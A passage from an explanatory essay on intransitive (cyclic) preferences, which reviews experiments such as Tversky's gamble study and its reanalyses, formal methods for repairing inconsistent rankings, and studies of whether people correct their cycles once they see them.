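| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The cards gave each prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to ignore the small difference in chance between neighbouring gambles and pick the larger prize. He expected the same people to pick e over a, where the difference in chance was easy to see.

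In a preliminary session, eighteen Harvard undergraduates chose three times between a and e and three times between each pair of neighbours. Tversky kept the eight who mostly chose as he had predicted, favouring the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs and e over a. Over five weekly sessions, these eight then faced each of the ten possible pairs 20 times.

Six of the eight participants violated weak stochastic transitivity, always in the predicted direction. One of them picked a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but picked e over a 85% of the time. Another said afterwards that he had chosen by the prize when two gambles were close and by the chance of winning when they were far apart. The violations were significant for five participants by Tversky's statistical test.

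Because Tversky selected these participants for their apparent cycles, the results are little help in estimating how many people have them. The preliminary session gives a rough idea. Eight of the 18 students (44%) met the selection criterion, compared with about 16% expected if they had chosen by tossing coins. Tversky then gave a similar short test to 36 other students. Thirteen met the criterion with the original gambles, but only six did when he doubled the differences in the chance of winning, about as many as coin tosses would produce. Eight did when he made the differences between prizes smaller. The pattern therefore depends heavily on how the gambles are spaced.

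#### Cycles predicted by regret

In 1991, Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden tested whether people's choices form the cycles that regret theory predicts. They argued that participants' answers formed the predicted cycle significantly more often than its reverse, which random choice would not explain.

But people with a transitive ranking who make mistakes can also produce one cycle more often than its reverse. Suppose everyone ranks A ≻ B ≻ C and picks the wrong option from each pair 10% of the time. The cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A takes one mistake, choosing C over A, and happens about 8% of the time. The reverse cycle takes two mistakes and happens about 1% of the time. A mixture of orderings can have the same effect, as with Jim's advisor.

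*Risky decision making* (2016) calls the evidence from Tversky and from Loomes and his colleagues inconclusive, since transitive models could also explain it. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010) reported that researchers had not yet agreed on any situation that produces systematic violations of transitivity. They thought the main obstacle was distinguishing true violations from random error.

### The case that preferences are transitive after all

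In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne made the first challenge to Tversky's results, showing that his statistical test did not suit a hypothesis made up of inequalities. When they used a correct test, only one of the eight participants significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years, but fewer than 25 of the correction. However, more than one participant may have violated weak stochastic transitivity. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, report that later, more accurate methods give three significant violations.

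Regenwetter and colleagues argued that weak stochastic transitivity is the wrong condition to test, because a person whose ranking is transitive at every moment but changes over time can violate it. They tested the triangle inequality instead. Five gambles give 20 of these inequalities, and the participant described above violated six. For example, this person picked a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60% and a over e 15%, and 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15, which exceeds the limit of 1. But with only 20 choices per pair, violations this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.34). Only one of Tversky's eight participants violated the inequalities significantly, even though Tversky had selected them for their apparent cycles.

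They also ran a new experiment with 18 undergraduates at the University of Illinois, without any preselection. Each participant chose 20 times between every pair of gambles in three sets:

- Tversky's gambles, with prizes raised to 2007 prices.
- Five cash gambles that all had the same average payout of $8.80, to make the trade-off between prize and chance harder.
- Five gambles for prizes such as sandwiches, film rentals and paperback books.

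The experimenters mixed the questions with others so that participants would be less likely to remember their earlier answers. One participant significantly violated the triangle inequalities with both Tversky's gambles and the other cash gambles, and nobody did with the non-cash prizes. These were two significant results in 54 tests, about as many as the tests' 5% error rate would produce if everyone's choices came from a mixture of orderings.

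A test can also miss violations because it is too weak. Regenwetter and colleagues checked for this by simulating data from 1,000 randomly chosen sets of probabilities that violate the inequalities, and their test detected the violation in 77% of cases. None of the simulated data sets satisfied all 20 inequalities, whereas 23 of the 54 real ones did.

Their results also show why counting cycles is misleading. Five gambles contain ten sets of three, so 20 rounds of questions give 200 chances to observe a cycle. The participant with significant violations had 29 cycles with Tversky's gambles and 46 with the other cash gambles. But 12 data sets without a significant violation contained more than 29 cycles, and six of those satisfied every inequality. Cycles are common when someone switches often between orderings or has to choose without a strong preference.

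Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed 107 datasets pooled across participants, including those of May and of Loomes and his colleagues. Twelve violated the inequalities, four of them significantly. The researchers gave these results less weight, partly because some of the studies let people review and change their answers.

Whether people's choices count as transitive depends on which condition we use. Ok and Tserenjigmid combined Tversky's eight participants with the 18 from Illinois and found four people whose choices fit a mixture of orderings but violate weak stochastic transitivity, and seven whose choices fit a mixture but violate moderate stochastic transitivity. Regenwetter and colleagues would not count these people as intransitive, but someone who thinks a rational person should have a stable ranking would count them as inconsistent.

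### Birnbaum's true-and-error model

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agreed that the evidence for cycles was weak but objected to using the triangle inequality as the test. The inequality uses only the overall proportions for each pair, and very different patterns of answers can produce almost the same proportions. In his example, two people each answer all three questions in 100 rounds.

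| Answers in one round | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| A ≻ B ≻ C | 33 | 0 |
| B ≻ C ≻ A | 34 | 0 |
| C ≻ A ≻ B | 33 | 0 |
| Cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A | 0 | 66 |
| Cycle A ≻ C ≻ B ≻ A | 0 | 34 |

Two people can both pick A over B, B over C and C over A about two thirds of the time, and both satisfy the triangle inequality, even though one gives transitive answers in every round and the other never does. Birnbaum concluded that researchers should analyse the whole pattern of answers in each round. This is no longer possible for Tversky's experiment, because nobody kept the data in that form.

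Birnbaum's alternative is the true-and-error model. It assumes that a person has a fixed set of true preferences during each round, which may or may not be transitive, and sometimes makes a mistake in reporting them. To measure the mistakes, the experimenter asks about each pair twice in the same round. Suppose a person truly prefers A to B with probability p and makes a mistake with probability e. There are then three possible results:

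- A both times: p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e².
- B both times: (1 − p)(1 − e)² + pe².
- One of each: 2e(1 − e).

When a person with a fixed preference answers the same question twice, their answers differ only if they make exactly one mistake, so the chance of different answers depends only on the error rate, e. If people change their answers 18% of the time, the error rate is 10%. The experimenter can then work out how many cycles mistakes alone would produce, and use the number of cycles beyond that to estimate how many people have cyclic preferences.

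#### Whether answers are independent

The two approaches differ mainly in what they assume to be independent. The test used by Regenwetter and colleagues assumes that each answer comes from a fresh draw from the person's orderings, so one answer doesn't help predict the next. Birnbaum assumes only that mistakes are independent of one another.

He supported his view with an experiment he and Gutierrez had published in 2007. The 327 participants chose twice between every pair of gambles, which were modified versions of Tversky's with prizes 100 times as large. For one pair, 71 people changed their answer. Given how popular each gamble was, about 146 would have changed if the two answers had been unrelated. For all ten pairs, the two answers were related in this way, and the true-and-error model fitted them well.

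This result shows that different people have different lasting preferences, so it is mainly evidence against treating pooled answers as independent. In the individual data from Illinois, Birnbaum also found that 15 of the 18 participants gave more similar answers in rounds close together than in rounds far apart. If people drew a new ordering for every question from the same mixture, the time between rounds should make no difference. Their preferences may instead have changed gradually during the experiment.

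#### What Birnbaum found

Despite this dispute, Birnbaum also concluded that most people have transitive preferences. For one set of three gambles in the 2007 experiment, he and Gutierrez estimated that only 1% of participants had truly cyclic preferences. Among the 183 people who answered most consistently, 77% had the same transitive ranking and 9% had the opposite one.

Birnbaum suspects that a few real cycles exist. One of the Illinois participants did not significantly violate the triangle inequalities but showed Tversky's pattern with four of the five gambles. In the three neighbouring pairs, this person chose the larger prize 80%, 85% and 90% of the time, but between the first and last of the four, they chose the better chance 80% of the time. The complete cycle appeared in 12 of the 20 rounds. On the assumptions of Regenwetter and colleagues, a transitive person would have at most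 a 0.8% chance of producing that many. But there are five ways to pick four gambles out of five, so Birnbaum was not sure that the cycle was real.

Birnbaum doubts that such people follow a rule like that of Tversky's employer. In one test of the rule, 95% of people preferred a 5% chance of $4.25 and otherwise $3.25 to a 5% chance of $7.25 and otherwise $1.25. When the chance of the larger prize rose to 95% in both gambles, only 7% still preferred the first. Someone who compares gambles one feature at a time would make the same choice both times, because the two gambles in each pair have the same chance of the larger prize, and the prizes did not change. Birnbaum thinks cycles are more likely to arise because two discs with slightly different shaded areas can look identical.

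### How many people have reliable cycles

For gambles like Tversky's, estimates of the share of participants who violate transitivity range from about 1% to about a quarter. The highest come from Bayesian analyses of four repetitions of Tversky's experiment, which Ranyard and colleagues summarise. These analyses compare how probable the observed choices are under a transitive model and under a model that allows any choice probabilities. They gave strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for more than 20% of participants, and against the triangle inequality for about a quarter.

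These figures may be too high for people in general. One of the four experiments had preselected its participants, as Tversky had. The threshold for strong evidence was also fairly low, since the choices had to be only about three times as probable under the unrestricted model. Ranyard and colleagues applied conventional tests to Tversky's data and two of the repetitions, and calculate that the triangle inequality fits poorly for 9% of participants.

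They also tested two models that could explain the cycles. In the first, people ignore differences below some threshold, as Tversky's employer does. In the second, they weigh the difference in chance against the difference in prize, but the weight of a difference does not grow in proportion to its size. For about 20% of all participants, a version of the second model that allows violations of weak stochastic transitivity or the triangle inequality fitted significantly better than the first model. Most of the people whose choices strongly supported this version also provided strong evidence against the transitive models. This makes it harder to dismiss all the cycles as noise, although Tversky had designed the gambles to produce them.

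Together, these results suggest that a minority of people reliably choose in cycles among gambles with this spacing. The minority is probably small among people who weren't preselected. Better statistics may not settle the exact share. Fosgerau and Rehbeck conclude from their result about preferences over ways of randomising that researchers cannot identify nontransitive preferences from choice frequencies alone and need other evidence, such as decision times or brain imaging.

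There is less evidence of cycles in other tasks. Si re-examined two experiments, one on snacks and one in which people judged how similar images were. In both, the pooled choices violated strong stochastic transitivity, but differences between people were enough to explain the violations. In the snack experiment, for instance, about half the participants might always choose chocolate over fruit, while the other half always choose fruit. KitKat would then beat fruit snacks only narrowly in the pooled choices, even if it clearly beat M&M's.

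Regenwetter and other colleagues have recently extended the research to moral judgement. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026), which adapted the method to test AI systems, reports that people's moral judgements were transitive. The judgements concerned violations of seven moral principles, such as fairness, loyalty and care for others' physical wellbeing. Most people ranked physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. This evidence is closer to the philosophical debate about "better than", because it concerns what people judge to be worse rather than which prize they want. But it does not test Temkin's claim, since the seven principles do not form a series like his.

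## How an inconsistent set of preferences can be repaired

Someone who discovers a cycle in their own preferences may want to remove it. Mr. S prefers contract A to B, B to C and C to A. He can get a transitive ranking by reversing any one of these preferences, but each reversal gives a different ranking, so he has to decide which preference to give up.

| Preference he reverses | Resulting ranking |
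|---|---|
| C ≻ A | A ≻ B ≻ C |
| A ≻ B | B ≻ C ≻ A |
| B ≻ C | C ≻ A ≻ B |

Each contract comes first in one of these rankings and last in another. Any other strict ranking, such as C ≻ B ≻ A, would require Mr. S to reverse two preferences.

He might instead withdraw C ≻ A without adopting the opposite preference. That removes the cycle, but transitivity still fails, because A ≻ B and B ≻ C require A ≻ C. He must either accept A ≻ C, which reverses his old preference, or withdraw another preference too. If he also withdraws B ≻ C, he still prefers A to B but no longer ranks C against either.

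### Hansson's theory of preference change

In the 1990s the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson developed a theory of changes in preference, modelled on the logic of belief revision. In that logic, developed by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, people who learn something that contradicts their beliefs accept the new information and give up as little as possible of what they believed before. According to *Efficient minimal preference change*, by Alechina, Liu and Logan, Hansson distinguished four kinds of change: adopting a preference, withdrawing one, adding an option and removing an option.

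Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, uses three restaurants to show how a person adopts a new preference. A diner prefers Afghan food to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese, and therefore Afghan to Chinese. After trying the Afghan and Chinese menus, the diner comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan. In Hansson's model, the diner must keep the new preference, restore consistency and change the other preferences as little as possible. Three rankings put Chinese above Afghan.

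| New ranking | Old preferences reversed | Distance from old ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladeshi ≻ Chinese ≻ Afghan | 2 | 4 |
| Chinese ≻ Afghan ≻ Bangladeshi | 2 | 4 |
| Chinese ≻ Bangladeshi ≻ Afghan | 3 | 6 |

The distance counts every preference that the diner drops or adds, so each reversal counts twice. Minimal change excludes the ranking at distance 6 but leaves a tie between the other two. Hansson's model lets the diner break the tie by marking some preferences as the last to change, but the diner has to decide which ones.

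Grüne-Yanoff gives three reasons for changing preferences as little as possible. Revising preferences takes effort, and some, such as those that come from addiction, are very hard to give up. An old preference may preserve the result of reasoning that the person has since forgotten. People also need fairly stable preferences to make long-term plans and to keep a sense of who they are. Only the second is a reason to think an old preference is correct, and it is less persuasive once a person finds that their preferences conflict.

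The size of a change also depends on what we count. Suppose the diner ranks four restaurants A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D and comes to prefer C to A. Moving A to the bottom changes the position of one restaurant but reverses three preferences. Moving C to the top also moves one restaurant but reverses only two preferences. Grüne-Yanoff favours counting preferences, because the effort of revision depends on how many a person has to change.

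Gaps in a person's preferences can make a repair easier to choose. Suppose two diners prefer Afghan food to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese. The first also prefers Afghan to Chinese, but the second has never compared those two. Both then come to prefer Chinese to Bangladeshi, and later Bangladeshi to Afghan. The first diner's preferences now form a cycle, so he must also reverse either Afghan over Chinese or the recent preference for Chinese over Bangladeshi, and the two repairs are equally small. The second diner has no cycle to repair, because she has no preference between Afghan and Chinese. This solution requires us to allow gaps and rule out only cycles.

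#### Withdrawing a preference

Withdrawing a preference can mean giving up several others that imply it. In an example from Alechina and colleagues, Alice ranks apples first, then pears, oranges and bananas. She learns that bananas are much healthier than apples and comes to prefer them, so she must withdraw her preference for apples over bananas. But her other preferences still imply it, because she prefers apples to pears and pears to bananas, and also apples to oranges and oranges to bananas.

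She could stop preferring apples to pears and to oranges. With the new preference added, her ranking becomes:

Pears ≻ oranges ≻ bananas ≻ apples

Or she could stop preferring pears and oranges to bananas, which gives:

Bananas ≻ apples ≻ pears ≻ oranges

Both repairs require Alice to give up the same number of preferences, as does a third that leads to pears ≻ bananas ≻ apples ≻ oranges. If she has learned that bananas are healthier than she thought, moving bananas up seems more sensible than moving apples down, but counting the preferences she gives up ignores why her preference changed.

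### Suggestions and commands

Other people's suggestions and commands can also change preferences. In *Dynamic logic of preference upgrade* (2007), van Benthem and Liu treat a suggestion as removing weak preferences and a command as adding them. Suppose someone is indifferent between taking a trip and staying at home, and a friend suggests the trip. Taking the suggestion removes the view that home is at least as good as the trip, so the person now prefers the trip. If the person had no view about how the two options compare, the suggestion would have nothing to remove, but a command to take the trip would add the missing preference.

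A suggestion never makes transitive preferences intransitive. Suppose x ≽ y and y ≽ z survive a suggestion to take a trip, but x ≽ z does not. The suggestion removes only preferences for staying at home over taking a trip, so x must involve staying at home and z a trip. If y involves a trip, the suggestion would have removed x ≽ y, and if y involves staying at home, it would have removed y ≽ z, so the two preferences could not both have survived.

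Suggestions can still leave gaps in a person's preferences. If one friend suggests a trip and another suggests staying at home, a person who was indifferent between the two ends up with no view about which is better.

This logic starts from transitive preferences, so it describes how an ordering can change but not directly how to repair a cycle. But van Benthem and Liu also describe a stronger operation that puts every option of one kind above all the others and keeps the old preferences within each group. If Mr. S used it to follow the instruction "put A first", he would keep B ≻ C and end up with A ≻ B ≻ C. Putting B or C first would lead to the other two smallest repairs. The operation removes his cycle only because someone has already decided which contract should come first. Van Benthem and Liu note that it also gives a great deal of weight to the most recent instruction.

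### When some preferences are stronger than others

The three repairs are no longer tied if some preferences are stronger than others. Suppose someone makes 100 choices between each pair of options and picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 80% and C over A 55%. We can then measure each repair by how many of the 300 choices go against the ranking it produces.

| Preference reversed | New ranking | Choices against it |
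|---|---|---|
| C ≻ A | A ≻ B ≻ C | 10 + 20 + 55 = 85 |
| B ≻ C | C ≻ A ≻ B | 10 + 80 + 45 = 135 |
| A ≻ B | B ≻ C ≻ A | 90 + 20 + 45 = 155 |

Reversing C ≻ A requires the least change, and none of the other three strict rankings requires less. This is also the natural choice if we suspect that the 55% is noise, since a person with no preference between A and C would often pick C 55 times out of 100.

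The frequencies may not measure how much a preference matters, though. People can choose almost at random between two options because they find them hard to compare, even when a great deal is at stake.

The smallest repair, which reverses the weakest preference, can also produce a ranking that is hard to justify. One of Tversky's participants picked gamble a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60% and e over a 85%. Reversing the preference for c over e gives e ≻ a ≻ c, which puts c last. But c is halfway between a and e in both prize and chance of winning, and its average payout is also between theirs, so c comes second whether the gambles are ranked by prize alone (a ≻ c ≻ e) or by chance of winning or average payout alone (e ≻ c ≻ a).

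### Larger sets of preferences

With more options, we can draw the preferences as a graph, with a point for each option and an arrow from the preferred option in each pair to the other. A cycle is a path along the arrows that returns to its start, and the smallest repair reverses the fewest arrows needed to remove every cycle.

The other preferences sometimes determine which one to reverse. The blogger niplav, in *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, gives an example that amounts to ranking four options A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D, except for preferring D to A. The preference for D over A is the only one that is part of every cycle, so reversing it is the only way to make the preferences consistent with a single reversal.

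A set of preferences rarely has a single smallest repair when many comparisons are missing. In sets that niplav generated by computer, many of which had missing comparisons, the average number of equally small repairs rose from about 4 with three options to about 21 with five.

Finding even one smallest repair can be hard, though small cases are manageable. Trying every ranking soon becomes impractical, because ten options have 3,628,800 strict rankings and twenty have more than two billion billion. We also cannot repair the cycles one at a time, because they overlap and reversing an arrow to break one cycle can create another. In a later essay, niplav shows that the problem is NP-hard, using a known result about finding the ranking closest to a complete set of strict preferences. A method whose running time grew only as a fixed power of the number of options would therefore also solve thousands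 of other problems for which nobody has found such a method.

Withdrawing a single preference is much easier, and Alechina and colleagues give a method whose running time grows in proportion to the number of options. Withdrawing several at once is NP-hard, because the best way to withdraw one may depend on the others. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice, and therefore tea to juice, but wants to withdraw the preferences for tea over juice and tea over coffee. Giving up those two is enough. But someone who withdraws tea over juice first might also give up coffee over juice, so that tea over juice no longer follows, and would then lose all three preferences after withdrawing tea over coffee.

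A faster approach is to find scores that fit the preferences as closely as possible. niplav considers one such method, HodgeRank, whose running time grows with the cube of the number of options. If every pair has a strict preference of equal strength, an option's score depends only on how many others it beats. In the four-option example, A and B each beat two others, while C and D each beat one. The method therefore ranks A and B equal first and C and D equal last. This discards the preferences for A over B and C over D, although the inconsistency could be removed while keeping both. Mr. S's three contracts would all get the same score, making him indifferent between them.

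### Revising the reasons behind a ranking

A person often holds several preferences for the same reason, so changing one gives them reason to change another. Grüne-Yanoff supposes that the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants both have a Pakistani chef. A diner who comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan may then have reason to prefer Chinese to Bangladeshi as well. The resulting ranking is Chinese ≻ Bangladeshi ≻ Afghan, which minimal change excluded. He acknowledges that Hansson's model does not easily accommodate such connections.

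In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List (2010) model preferences as based on reasons. A person's preferences depend on which properties of the options are "motivationally salient" to them, and may change when a property becomes or stops being salient. In a related paper, *A model of non-informational preference change*, they represent each option as a point in a multidimensional space, where only some dimensions affect the person's preferences. The dimensions that matter can change without the person learning anything new. The standard assumption, by contrast, is that people's fundamental preferences are fixed and their rankings of options change only in response to information.

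Mr. S, for instance, knows the rank and salary of every post from the start. If he considered only rank, he would prefer A to B and B to C, and if he considered only salary, he would prefer C to B and B to A. If both matter to him, he could ask himself how much salary a step up in rank is worth.

| Value of each step in rank | A: full professor, $5,000 | B: associate, $5,500 | C: assistant, $6,000 | Ranking |
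|---|---|---|---|---|
| $600 | $6,200 | $6,100 | $6,000 | A ≻ B ≻ C |
| $400 | $5,800 | $5,900 | $6,000 | C ≻ B ≻ A |

If he settles on $400, he reverses two of his three original preferences, although reversing one would have removed the cycle. The rankings B ≻ C ≻ A and C ≻ A ≻ B each reverse only one, but neither is possible if every step in rank has the same value. Mr. S therefore has to choose between keeping as many of his preferences as possible and having a ranking he can explain.

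Thinking about reasons does not always remove a cycle. Maurice's preferences form one because cowardice matters to him only when he could have gone to the mountains. His ranking would be transitive if he weighed the same considerations the same way in every comparison, but he may see no reason to.

### Which preference was the mistake

Counting reversals can help find a mistake if mistakes are rare and unrelated. Suppose a person has a true ranking, every ranking was equally likely beforehand, and each stated preference has the same small chance of being wrong, independently of the others. Then the ranking that needs the fewest reversals is the most likely to be true. For Mr. S, three rankings tie for the fewest reversals.

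The method can fail badly when the mistakes have a common cause. The self-torturer prefers each setting above 0 to the one below it, but prefers setting 0 to setting 1000. Reversing any one of these preferences removes the cycle. If he reverses his preference for 51 over 50, his new ranking runs from 50 down to 0, then from 1000 down to 51. This puts the agony of setting 1000 above setting 51, which hurts far less.

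Comparisons between distant settings would count against such a ranking, so the result depends partly on which comparisons we include. But if Voorhoeve and Binmore are right that he goes wrong by ignoring small increases in pain, and if the extra pain outweighs the extra money beyond setting 50, then he has to reverse his preference at each of the 950 steps from 50 to 1000. Quinn would deny that those preferences were mistakes. This disagreement is about whether each small increase in pain is worth $10,000, and we cannot settle it by counting reversals.

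## Whether people correct their cycles when they see them

Someone who sees a cycle in their own preferences may have a view about which preference was the mistake. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage described reversing one of his preferences, and wrote that in doing so "I have corrected an error". He granted that preferences cannot be in error in one sense, because they are entirely subjective, but held that they can be in a subtler sense.

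Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, made this idea testable in an experiment. They call a violation of an axiom a mistake if the person would not maintain it after understanding what the axiom and their own choices imply. By this definition, Mr. S's cycle is a mistake if he changes a preference to remove it when someone points it out, but not if he understands the problem and keeps all three preferences. The definition depends on Mr. S's own judgment, so someone who thinks that reason requires transitivity could still call him irrational for keeping the cycle.

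Much of the research concerns a different axiom, independence, which Savage also defended. Under this axiom, a preference between two lotteries should not change when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third. For example, someone who prefers $10 for sure to an 80% chance of $13.50 should also prefer a 25% chance of $10 to a 20% chance of $13.50, because each option in the second pair is a one-in-four chance of getting the corresponding option in the first. But people often choose the sure $10 in the first pair and the 20% chance of $13.50 in the second. A person can violate independence without having cyclic preferences, so a willingness to correct one kind of violation is little evidence of a willingness to correct the other.

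### Early experiments

In 1968 Kenneth MacCrimmon gave people choices in which he expected them to violate various axioms, discussed the violations with them, and let them change their answers. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine report in *Reconsidering mistakes* (2026) that this study and a 1979 study by MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson suggested that people find transitivity compelling and want to correct violations of it. In the 1979 study, people rated their agreement with written rules from zero to ten, but the experimenters did not ask them to compare the rules with their choices.

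Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky got a different result in 1974 when they tested the sure-thing principle, Savage's version of independence. They gave participants written arguments for and against their earlier choices, and few changed their minds. The study had only 29 participants and used hypothetical choices, according to *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026).

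Bayle and colleagues criticize the early work for small samples, little or no payment tied to the answers, and discussions that the experimenter could steer. MacCrimmon's participants discussed their choices with an expert on decision making, and some may have changed their answers out of embarrassment. The early experimenters also presented each argument as it applied to one particular decision, so it is unclear whether someone who changed an answer accepted the axiom in general or only in that case.

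### An experiment in which people choose their own rules

Nielsen and Rehbeck tried to avoid these problems by asking people which rules they wanted to follow before showing them any violation. Their main experiment had 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, and covered six axioms, including transitivity and independence. It had three stages:

1. Participants decided which rules they wanted to make choices for them.
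2. They chose between lotteries in 33 questions, most of which the experimenters had picked because earlier participants had violated an axiom on similar ones.
3. They saw each conflict between a rule they had adopted and their own choices, and could change either, both or neither.

In the first stage, coloured circles stood for lotteries with prizes between $0 and $30. Under the transitivity rule, if a participant picked A over B and B over C, the experimenters would pick A over C for them. Participants did not know which lottery each circle stood for, so they had to judge the rule in general.

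Adopting a rule could affect participants' pay. If the dice selected the transitivity rule for payment, participants who had adopted it received the lottery it picked, while the others made the last choice themselves. Someone who thought the rule would sometimes pick the wrong lottery had a reason to turn it down. But someone who expected to choose transitively anyway also had little reason to adopt it, except to save the effort of another choice. Refusing the rule is therefore weaker evidence of disagreement with it than adopting it is of agreement.

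Participants might also adopt a rule just because an experimenter showed it to them. To check for this, Nielsen and Rehbeck paired each axiom with a deliberately unappealing control rule that prescribed the opposite. Under the control rule for transitivity, anyone who has picked A over B and B over C is given C over A, which always creates a cycle. They also mixed in six meaningless rules, which made the pairs harder to notice.

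In the third stage, participants saw the rule next to their choices that conflicted with it, with an explanation of what they would have chosen under the rule. The original and revised answers each had a separate chance of being selected for payment. Participants could leave all their answers unchanged without any effort.

#### What people did with their cycles

Most participants (83%) adopted transitivity, compared with 11% who adopted its control rule. Yet 43% of those who adopted transitivity then violated it. Across all six axioms, people who had adopted an axiom violated it about as often as those who had not (30% and 24% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance).

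People who had adopted transitivity as a rule violated it 41 times. Nielsen and Rehbeck's online appendix shows that these violations came from two very different kinds of question.

| Response | Lottery against sure amounts | Three lotteries | All transitivity violations | Violations of the control rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed lottery choices to fit the rule | 22 | 5 | 27 (66%) | 0 |
| Dropped the rule | 0 | 2 | 2 (5%) | 11 (50%) |
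| Left the conflict standing | 5 | 2 | 7 (17%) | 5 (23%) |
| Made other changes | 5 | 0 | 5 (12%) | 6 (27%) |
| Total | 32 | 9 | 41 | 22 |

The five people in the "other changes" row for transitivity changed some of their choices but remained inconsistent. Of the 29 people who resolved the conflict between their choices and the rule, 27 did so by changing their choices.

The control rule produced the opposite pattern. Choosing transitively violated this rule, so participants who wanted to fit their choices to it would have had to create a cycle on purpose. Half the time, they dropped the rule instead. According to the paper's main table, nobody changed their choices to fit the rule, but in the appendix three of the six "other changes" are such cases. Either way, the comparison is based on about a dozen people, because so few had adopted the control rule.

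#### Two kinds of cycle

Most of the transitivity violations were cycles of a rather trivial sort. In six separate questions, participants chose between a fixed lottery (a 75% chance of $25 and otherwise $5) and a sure amount, which ranged from $14 to $16.50. Suppose someone takes a sure $15 over the lottery, but takes the lottery over a sure $16. Since they surely prefer $16 to $15, their preferences form a cycle:

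$16 ≻ $15 ≻ lottery ≻ $16

This can easily happen by accident if the person values the lottery at about $15 and finds all six questions close. The error is also easy to see, and the person loses little by correcting it, because they hardly care which option they get in the questions that need changing. So it is unsurprising that 22 of the 32 violations ended with a consistent set of choices and that nobody gave up transitivity because of one.

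Only nine violations were cycles among three lotteries, like those of Tversky's participants. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested for these cycles with questions from the experiments that Loomes, Starmer and Sugden designed to test regret theory. About 91 people had adopted transitivity and each answered two sets of these questions, so about 5% of the sets produced a cycle. People with transitive preferences would produce as many cycles if they picked the wrong lottery in roughly one choice out of twenty.

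Bayle and colleagues also suspect that inattention caused the cycles, since one lottery in each set was clearly better than the others. In the first set, the best lottery paid $11.60 on average and the other two paid about $8. Five of the nine cycles ended with the person correcting their choices, two with the person dropping the rule, and two with no change. These are too few cases to say much about people who have a reason for their cycle.

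In another version of the experiment, participants had to pay $1 to make a choice themselves instead of leaving it to the rule. They violated transitivity another 40 times, and in 30 of those cases they changed their choices to fit the rule. Again, most of the violations (35 of the 40) came from the questions about sure amounts.

### The reanalysis

Across all six axioms, participants in the main experiment changed their lottery choices to fit the axiom in 47% of violations and dropped the axiom in 13%. Later authors have often cited these results as evidence that violations of the axioms in general are mistakes. Bayle and colleagues checked whether the results hold for each axiom separately.

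Bayle and colleagues first reproduced the published figures from the original data and code. Nielsen and Rehbeck had treated each violation as a separate observation, so someone with many violations counted many times. Bayle and colleagues instead calculated, for each person and each rule, the share of violations that the person corrected by changing their choices. People corrected violations of an axiom significantly more often than violations of its control rule for only two of the six axioms, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under the second axiom, someone who picks A from a menu of A, B and C should also pick A when only A and B are available.

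People may still accept the other four axioms, even though the differences for these were not significant. One of the four, consistency, requires people to choose the same option when they face the same pair twice. Participants resolved 79% of these violations by changing their choices, but they violated its control rule only seven times, which leaves little to compare with. The result for independence is more convincing because Nielsen and Rehbeck had also tested that axiom online with 500 people, who changed their choices to fit the axiom in 31% of violations and to fit its opposite equally often.

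Bayle and colleagues then ran a new experiment with 451 people online, but it tested only independence of irrelevant alternatives. They decided against testing transitivity because so few people adopt its control rule that they would have had little to compare. The evidence on transitivity is therefore still the original 41 violations and the similar pattern in the version with the $1 charge.

The new experiment found the same effect, but it was much smaller. On average, people corrected 21% of their violations of the axiom and 7% of their violations of the control rule. In the original laboratory data, the figures were 71% and 17%. As many as 51% of the online participants adopted the control rule, even though it required them to pick B over A after they had picked A from all three options. Many of them probably didn't understand the rules or didn't pay much attention. We cannot tell whether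 the 66% figure for transitivity would shrink as much in a larger sample.

Bayle and colleagues suggest that people correct violations of transitivity because the rule is simple. Independence and two of the other axioms involve lotteries whose prizes are lotteries, and people may fail to recognise a violation even when they see it on the screen. But Bayle and colleagues also suggest that people who keep violating independence reject the axiom. These explanations lead to different conclusions because, by Nielsen and Rehbeck's definition, a violation that someone keeps only because they have not understood it could still be a mistake.

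### People who keep their cycles

Herweg and colleagues ran the most direct challenge to the finding about transitivity. The study, led from Bayreuth, took place in a laboratory in Bonn in 2022, and its main part had 237 participants. It kept the three stages but made several changes:

- Participants saw only the sensible rules, under the neutral name "choice assistants".
- The questions showed what both lotteries would pay for each number the computer might draw, so participants could see what they might regret.
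- Everyone reviewed all their choices for each axiom together, whether or not they had adopted it or violated it.

The study tested four axioms, including transitivity. Every violation of transitivity was a cycle among three lotteries. One set of questions used these lotteries, which depended on a single random draw.

| | Low numbers | Middle numbers | High numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery X | €24 | €5 | €5 |
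| Lottery Y | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| Lottery Z | €9 | €9 | €9 |

Under regret theory, someone might choose Y over X for fear of missing out on €14, Z over Y for fear of missing out on €9, and X over Z for fear of missing out on €24. This person has a reason for each choice and might want to keep the cycle.

In this experiment, 68% of participants adopted the rule of transitivity at first, and 28% had at least one cycle. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up with transitive choices and wanted the rule, and intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still had a cycle. Of the cases that fit either definition, 73% were intentional and 27% were mistakes.

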